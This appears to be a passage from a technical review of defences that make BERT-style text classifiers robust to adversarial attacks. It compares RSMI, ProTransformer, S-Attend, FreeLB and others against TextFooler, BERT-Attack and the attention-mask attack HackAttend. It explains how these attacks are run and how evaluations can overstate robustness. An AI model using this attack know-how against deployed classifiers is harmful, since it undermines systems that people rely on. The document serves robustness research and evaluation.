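Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add noise to the output of hidden layers. Their method, RSMI, also uses gradients to find the words that most influence the prediction, and replaces some of them with BERT's mask token. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT-base to 5.9%. Accuracy under attack was 34.9% with the noise alone and 56.4% with the full method. Clean accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.2%.

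Part of this gain may arise because random noise makes it harder for TextFooler to measure the small changes in the model's confidence that it uses to rank words. Moon and colleagues note that the best direction of attack is harder to find against a random network. An attacker who averaged many runs for each candidate word might do better, but would need many more queries.

The Gaussian guarantee holds only when embeddings move a limited distance, and replacing a word can move them a long way. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) therefore design separate kinds of noise for four changes to a text: replacing words with synonyms, reordering words, inserting them and deleting them. For deletion, the noise sets the embeddings of random words to zero. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, which is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which no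 permitted change is proven to alter the answer. The proof covers any attacker who makes only permitted changes to the text, even one who knows the model's parameters. It doesn't cover HackAttend, which changes the attention mask inside the model.

Could a developer certify a model against masks by keeping S-Attend's random masks at test time and taking a vote? Let p be the masking rate, and suppose an attacker blocks k further units. In a share pᵏ of the runs, the random masks already block all k, and the attacker changes nothing. Each answer's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − pᵏ, and the winning answer is safe if

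$$p_1-p_2>2\,(1-p^k)$$

At S-Attend's highest masking rate, 0.5, this simple proof requires a lead of more than 100 percentage points even against one blocked unit, so it can never certify an answer. A rate of 0.95 could certify an answer against six blocked units if its lead were above 53 points, but a model that loses 95% of its attention links would probably make many more mistakes. A more careful proof might require less masking.

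### ProTransformer: a robust average

ProTransformer changes the attention calculation in a finished model and needs no retraining. Hou and colleagues start from the fact that a head's output, the weighted average of the value vectors, is the point z that minimises

$$\sum_j a_j\,\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$$

Because the distances are squared, a distant value has a large influence on the result. Statisticians handle such outliers by replacing the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The version that worked best for BERT, the minimax concave penalty, stops growing beyond a distance γ. ProTransformer computes the new output in a few steps.

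1. Start from the ordinary attention average z.
2. Multiply each attention weight by max(1/‖v − z‖ − 1/γ, 0), which is smaller for more distant values and zero beyond γ.
3. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and compute a new average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually three times in all.

Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and values of 1, 1.2 and 8. Their ordinary weighted average is 2.48. With ProTransformer's default of γ = 4, the third value is too far from that average and gets a weight of zero. After one step, the output falls to 1.11, close to the average of the other two values. Attention smoothing would train the model to use more of the tokens, whereas ProTransformer uses fewer when their values differ widely.

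Hou and colleagues tested attention smoothing on AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics. The table gives accuracy in percent. TextBugger and DeepWordBug mainly misspell words, while PWWS replaces words with synonyms. For adversarial training, Hou and colleagues used examples from the same attack they then tested against.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
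|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| FreeLB | 94.2 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial training | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| ProTransformer | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| ProTransformer with adversarial training | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Without any training, ProTransformer roughly matched FreeLB and doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. Combining it with adversarial training worked best against all four attacks, so the two methods seem to correct partly different weaknesses. ProTransformer lowered clean accuracy by one point on its own and by almost nothing in the combined version. It also slowed predictions, with three steps raising the running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

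The gains depend on the penalty and the model. Two other penalties raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only to about 24%. With the best penalty, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.9% for ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, but only from 13.0% to 24.4% for RoBERTa. Hou and colleagues tuned γ for the best results, and a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect might choose a less effective value.

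The ProTransformer paper does not test attacks on the attention mask, and there is reason to doubt that the method would stop them. A mask shifts weight among ordinary values without creating extreme ones, and the robust average then favours whichever group has gained the most weight. In the earlier row with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on values of 1, −1 and 0, blocking the first token moves the ordinary attention output from 0.30 to −0.75, a change of 1.05. One ProTransformer step with γ = 4 gives 0.47 without the mask and −0.91 with it, a change of 1.38.

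## How smoothing and adversarial training compare

Liong and colleagues tested S-Attend against FreeLB, CreAT and data augmentation on ReClor and DREAM, and concluded that S-Attend makes a model about as robust as adversarial training does. The scores are close, but the team seems to have tested every defence on texts that TextFooler and BERT-Attack had altered to fool a different model, which makes all the defences look much stronger than they probably are.

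### The 2024 results

The table gives accuracy in percent on the original questions ("clean") and on questions altered by each attack. The augmented models were trained on extra examples made with the attack named in brackets.

| Training | ReClor, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DREAM, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
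| CreAT | 49.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| Augmented (TextFooler) | 47.8 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| Augmented (BERT-Attack) | 47.4 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| S-Attend, masking rate 0.1 | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| S-Attend, masking rate 0.2 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 49.6 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| S-Attend, masking rate 0.5 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 52.8 |

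S-Attend scores best under attack on ReClor, while FreeLB and CreAT score best on DREAM. All the defences score far higher than ordinary training.

S-Attend preserved clean accuracy better than augmentation on DREAM. Augmentation lowered it by 7.3 or 9.0 points, while S-Attend at its best masking rate lowered it by 0.3. This difference doesn't depend on how the attacks were run, and it is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. FreeLB and CreAT also kept their clean accuracy on DREAM, so S-Attend has this advantage only over augmentation.

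### Are the gaps larger than chance?

If a model answers a share p of n test questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Every ReClor accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with testing on 500 questions. DREAM's development set has about 2,040 questions. With these sample sizes, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.2 points on ReClor and 1.1 on DREAM. If two models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 3.2 points on ReClor and 1.6 on DREAM.

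| S-Attend at its best rate, compared with | TextFooler, points | BERT-Attack, points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB on ReClor | +1.2 | +1.6 | 3.2 |
| CreAT on ReClor | +4.8 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| FreeLB on DREAM | −1.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| CreAT on DREAM | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.6 |

None of these gaps reaches two standard errors. The models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are somewhat smaller, depending on how often one model was right where the other was wrong. S-Attend leads FreeLB by six questions on ReClor under TextFooler. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two models differed in this way on fewer than ten of the 500 questions, which is very unlikely for models trained separately. The 24-question lead over CreAT would be significant if the models differed on fewer than about 150, so that lead may be real.

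The gaps between S-Attend and FreeLB under TextFooler are within the margin of error, but that doesn't show the two methods are equally robust. If the samples are treated as separate, the 95% interval for S-Attend runs from 5 points behind FreeLB to 7 ahead on ReClor, and from 5 behind to 1.5 ahead on DREAM. These results fit a moderate disadvantage for S-Attend as well as they fit equality.

The standard error also does not include variation between training runs. Moon and colleagues trained BERT with FreeLB three times on IMDB, changing only the random initialisation. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.4% and 92.5%, but accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 0.5% to 10.5%. With RoBERTa it ranged from 0.2% to 17.3%. Liong and colleagues report one score per defence and no spread, so retraining might change the order of the defences in the table.

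### The choice of masking rate

S-Attend also had more opportunities to score well, because Liong and colleagues list results for it at three masking rates but only one version each of FreeLB and CreAT. They mark 0.5 as the best rate on ReClor and 0.2 as the best on DREAM, but don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing these rates.

Picking the best of three scores inflates the result even if the masking rate makes no difference. If the three versions were equally good, and for any two of them one was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the ReClor questions, the best would score about 1.2 points above their average by chance. That is as large as S-Attend's lead over FreeLB under TextFooler.

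With the rate fixed at 0.2 for both datasets, S-Attend scores 50.0% and 49.6% on ReClor, against FreeLB's 50.2% and 49.6%, and trails FreeLB by about 1.5 points on DREAM. At a rate of 0.5, S-Attend leads on ReClor but trails by 3.2 and 2.3 points on DREAM. S-Attend comes close to FreeLB in this test at a sensible rate, but the table gives no evidence that it is better.

### Signs of a static test set

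The larger problem is how the attacked questions were made. A static test set contains adversarial examples made once, against one model, and reused to score others. In an adaptive attack, the attacker makes new examples for each defended model, targeting that model's weaknesses. Liong and colleagues don't state which they used, but several details point to a static set.

The S-Attend paper describes its robust accuracies as results on "adversarial augmented test sets". Its code includes a command that generates a test set with TextFooler or BERT-Attack, and the S-Attend training script has an option for specifying a stored set of adversarial examples.

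The scores are stronger evidence that the test used a static set of altered questions. The model augmented with TextFooler examples got 47.8% on clean ReClor questions and 47.8% under BERT-Attack. An adaptive attack cannot raise accuracy, because it alters only the questions a model gets right. To leave accuracy unchanged, BERT-Attack would have had to fail on all 239 of those questions, after succeeding on 96% of the undefended model's correct answers. An unchanged score is unremarkable with a static set, since some altered questions turn right answers wrong and others turn wrong answers right.

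When TextFooler attacked the FreeLB-trained model on ReClor, the model's number of correct answers fell by only one, which implies an attack success rate of 0.4%. Only the undefended model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, as would be expected if the attacks had targeted only that model.

### Why a static set overstates robustness

TextFooler stops as soon as a substitution changes the target model's answer, so the altered text tends to lie just past that model's decision boundary. Another model with a slightly different boundary will often still answer correctly, even if a different substitution would fool it just as easily.

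Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much difference this makes in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler, and kept the altered texts. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested the new models on the stored texts and under a fresh attack. The table shows accuracy in percent for models without any defence.

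| Model | SST-2, stored texts | SST-2, fresh attack | IMDB, stored texts | IMDB, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original target | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| BERT, second seed | 45.4 | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| BERT, third seed | 45.8 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 2.5 |

Changing the seed raised accuracy on the stored IMDB texts by 73 points but gave no protection against fresh attacks. Similarly, RoBERTa with one new seed scored 77.5% on the stored texts and 3.5% under a fresh attack. Si and colleagues also report that models trained with adversarial data augmentation did well on stored texts and poorly under fresh attacks. On SST-2, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack only from 3.0% to 9.0%.

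Liong and colleagues' comparison lacks this control. Every defended model in their table was also newly trained, so some of its gain over the undefended model would have appeared without any defence. Under TextFooler, S-Attend kept 97% of its clean accuracy on ReClor and 85% on DREAM. In Si and colleagues' test, the reseeded BERT models kept about 50% on SST-2 and 79% on IMDB. The defences may therefore have improved robustness, but the tasks differ too much to tell by how much. Scoring a second, ordinarily trained BERT on the same stored questions would show how much of the gain came from the defences.

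Rerunning the attacks would be better still, and it would not take long. At the speed Liong and colleagues measured for TextFooler, attacking every correct answer of one model would take about 20 minutes on DREAM and 8 on ReClor, though attacking a more robust model would take longer.

### FreeLB and later defences under fresh attacks

Several benchmarks do attack each defended model separately. In most of them, FreeLB gives much less protection than in the 2024 comparison, and estimates of that protection vary widely.

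Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten existing defences and a new one, FreeLB++. FreeLB normally keeps its perturbation of the embeddings below a small size limit ε. FreeLB++ removes this limit and takes more steps. With steps of length α, t steps can move the embeddings at most tα from the starting point, so the number of steps now limits the size of the perturbation. They used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

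In their tests on AG News, raising FreeLB's size limit ε from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.9%. The gain fits the earlier calculation that FreeLB's usual perturbations are too small to reach another word. The larger perturbations didn't help against BERT-Attack, where accuracy fell from 43.6% to 42.5%.

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *SemRoDe* that, after many steps, these large perturbations move some embeddings closer to an unrelated word than to the original. In one news item, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". FreeLB assumes that the correct label stays the same, which is hard to defend when the words change this much.

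SemRoDe instead uses real word substitutions. It runs an attack on a tenth of the training texts and adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the model's internal features for the original and altered texts. The model thus learns to represent both groups similarly.

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended the testing to multiple-choice questions and attacked whole test sets instead of samples. They also proposed TTSO++, which during training divides the model's output scores by a temperature of about 10 before applying the softmax.

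The table gives accuracy in percent under fresh TextFooler attacks. SIQA has questions about social situations, with three options each. CSQA has common-sense questions, with five options each.

| Benchmark | Dataset | Model | Undefended | FreeLB | Strongest new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 19.1 | 31.6 | 51.5 (FreeLB++) |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 10.3 | 29.4 | 45.3 (FreeLB++) |
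| Moon and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 16.8 | 24.4 | 63.2 (RSMI) |
| Moon and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 5.9 | 10.5 | 56.4 (RSMI) |
| Formento and colleagues | MR | BERT | 13.8 | 16.4 (FreeLB++) | 40.0 (SemRoDe) |
| Wang and Lin | SST-2 | BERT | 6.6 | 8.6 | 43.3 (TTSO++) |
| Wang and Lin | SIQA | RoBERTa | 58.0 | 59.0 | 63.0 (TTSO++) |
| Wang and Lin | CSQA | RoBERTa | 48.2 | 48.7 | 50.9 (TTSO++) |

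FreeLB's gain ranges from half a point to 19 points, whereas in Liong and colleagues' comparison it was 49 points on ReClor and 37 on DREAM. The two multiple-choice datasets at the bottom are the closest to their tasks, and FreeLB gained one point or less on them. TextFooler did little damage on these datasets even to the undefended model, whose accuracy on SIQA fell only from 71.2% to 58.0%. It used about 16 queries per question on SIQA, against 170 on ReClor in Liong and colleagues' tests, so it probably had few words to replace.

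The results for FreeLB++ conflict. Li, Xu and colleagues found that it added 32 points on AG News, but Formento and colleagues found a gain of less than three points on MR. Their rounded percentages suggest that Formento and colleagues attacked 500 texts, in which case the gain was about 13 texts. Different attack settings probably explain part of the difference. Li, Xu and colleagues let the attacker change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, and required a similarity score of at least 0.84. Formento and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.5, which allows more damaging substitutions. Moon and colleagues did not test FreeLB++ because of a reported problem in reproducing it.

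Wang and Lin's version of FreeLB allows perturbations up to size 1, but it starts at 0.05 and takes only five steps of 0.03, so its perturbations never exceed 0.2. Their results therefore provide little evidence about FreeLB++ with 30 steps.

Their benchmark does lend S-Attend some indirect support. Label smoothing, which involves no search for harmful perturbations, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 to 12.3%, compared with 8.6% for FreeLB. It added about 10% to RoBERTa's training time on that dataset, while FreeLB made training 2.6 times as long. Another method that adds little training time, such as random masking, could plausibly match FreeLB under fresh attacks, although that may still provide very little protection.

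### FreeLB on a larger model

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested FreeLB on Llama 3 8B, a text-generating model about 70 times the size of BERT-base. In FEVER, a model checks factual claims, and in HotpotQA, it combines facts from several documents. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
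|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 24.5 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 40.6 | 82.1 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| CSQA | 68.1 | 48.0 | 74.1 | 22.1 |

On SIQA, FreeLB improved accuracy under attack mainly by raising clean accuracy, which rose 30 points. The models trained with and without it both kept just under four fifths of their clean accuracy under attack. On FEVER, the share kept rose from 47% to 88%, but on CSQA it fell from 70% to 30%, which left the defended model's accuracy under attack close to the 20% expected from guessing. Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that training on small shifts in the embeddings protects only inconsistently against attacks that change words.

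It is unclear whether a new attack was run against each model. The undefended model did better on attacked HotpotQA questions than on clean ones, which could not happen with an adaptive attack on the same questions. The altered questions may therefore have come from a fixed set or from a search that didn't use the model's answers.

### Fresh attacks that are still too weak

Rerunning an attack on the defended model isn't always enough to test the defence, because the defence can hide the small changes in confidence that TextFooler uses to rank words.

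Li, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with SAFER, a defence that makes many copies of a text with random synonyms and combines the model's predictions for them. Under the TextFooler attack on AG News, accuracy was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the output scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. The underlying model was the same, but the vote was often nearly unanimous and hardly changed when the attacker replaced one word. They recommend averaging scores when testing a defence, so that the attack can measure the effect of each word change.

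Random masking can have the same effect. Moon and colleagues trained a model on texts with randomly masked words and kept the masking at test time. With five masked words and one random copy of each text, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. The success rate rose to 96% with 50 copies, which average out most of the randomness. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attack. S-Attend uses no masks at test time, so it wouldn't have this problem.

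An extremely confident model can also mislead an attacker. Wang and Lin describe this "illusion of robustness" and argue that TTSO++ avoids it by softening the model's predictions. But training with a temperature of 10 tends to make the network produce scores about ten times as large. If the temperature is no longer applied after training, the model could become extremely confident. With two labels whose scores differ by 20, the probability of the leading label rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so deleting a word may not visibly change it. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with its default settings and don't specify the temperature they used during the attack. Repeating the attack with the scores rescaled before the words are ranked would show how much of TTSO++'s 37-point gain on SST-2 reflects real robustness.

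The "++" change can account for little of that gain. It adds half the prediction's entropy to the temperature, which is at most 0.35 for two labels, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. The version with a fixed temperature of 10 already reached 41.6%.

### Results against HackAttend

Liong and colleagues also ran HackAttend on the defended models. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, so a lower figure means a more robust model.

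| Training | ReClor, 1% budget | ReClor, 0.1% budget | DREAM, 1% budget | DREAM, 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 91.2 |
| S-Attend | 100.0 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 85.1 |
| FreeLB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 88.3 |
| CreAT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |

These attacks were almost certainly adaptive. HackAttend builds each mask from the gradients of the model it is attacking, and masks built for another model would be very unlikely to overturn every correct answer of three newly trained models.

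With the smaller budget, S-Attend has a clear advantage on ReClor. About 34 of its roughly 260 correct answers stayed correct under the attack, compared with none for FreeLB or CreAT. That gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. On DREAM, S-Attend leads FreeLB by 3.2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors, so a different training run could plausibly remove the lead. S-Attend's advantage makes sense because it is the only one of the three that trains on masked attention.

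S-Attend still gives only slight protection. If these results come from its best version on each dataset, its robust accuracy at the 0.1% budget was about 7% on ReClor and 10% on DREAM, far below random guessing, and at the 1% budget it was zero on ReClor and under 2% on DREAM. Training on random masks that block up to half of all attention units did not prepare the model for a much smaller mask aimed at its weak points.

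Liong and colleagues write that smoothing forces HackAttend to make more queries even where smoothing doesn't lower the success rate. They give no query counts for the defended models, so readers can't check this claim for the 1% budget on ReClor, the only case where it would matter.

The attack's success rate on the undefended ReClor model at the 0.1% budget is 99.6% here but 100.0% in the earlier test of different budgets. The difference is one question out of 259 answered correctly, which a slightly different rerun could explain. But the half-scale attack, which tries at most 36 masks at a 1% budget, also had a 99.6% success rate, and its result on DREAM matches the undefended 91.2% here. The columns labelled 0.1% might therefore show the half-scale attack. If so, S-Attend's advantage would be against a shorter search with larger masks, and its resistance to the smaller masks would be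 unknown.
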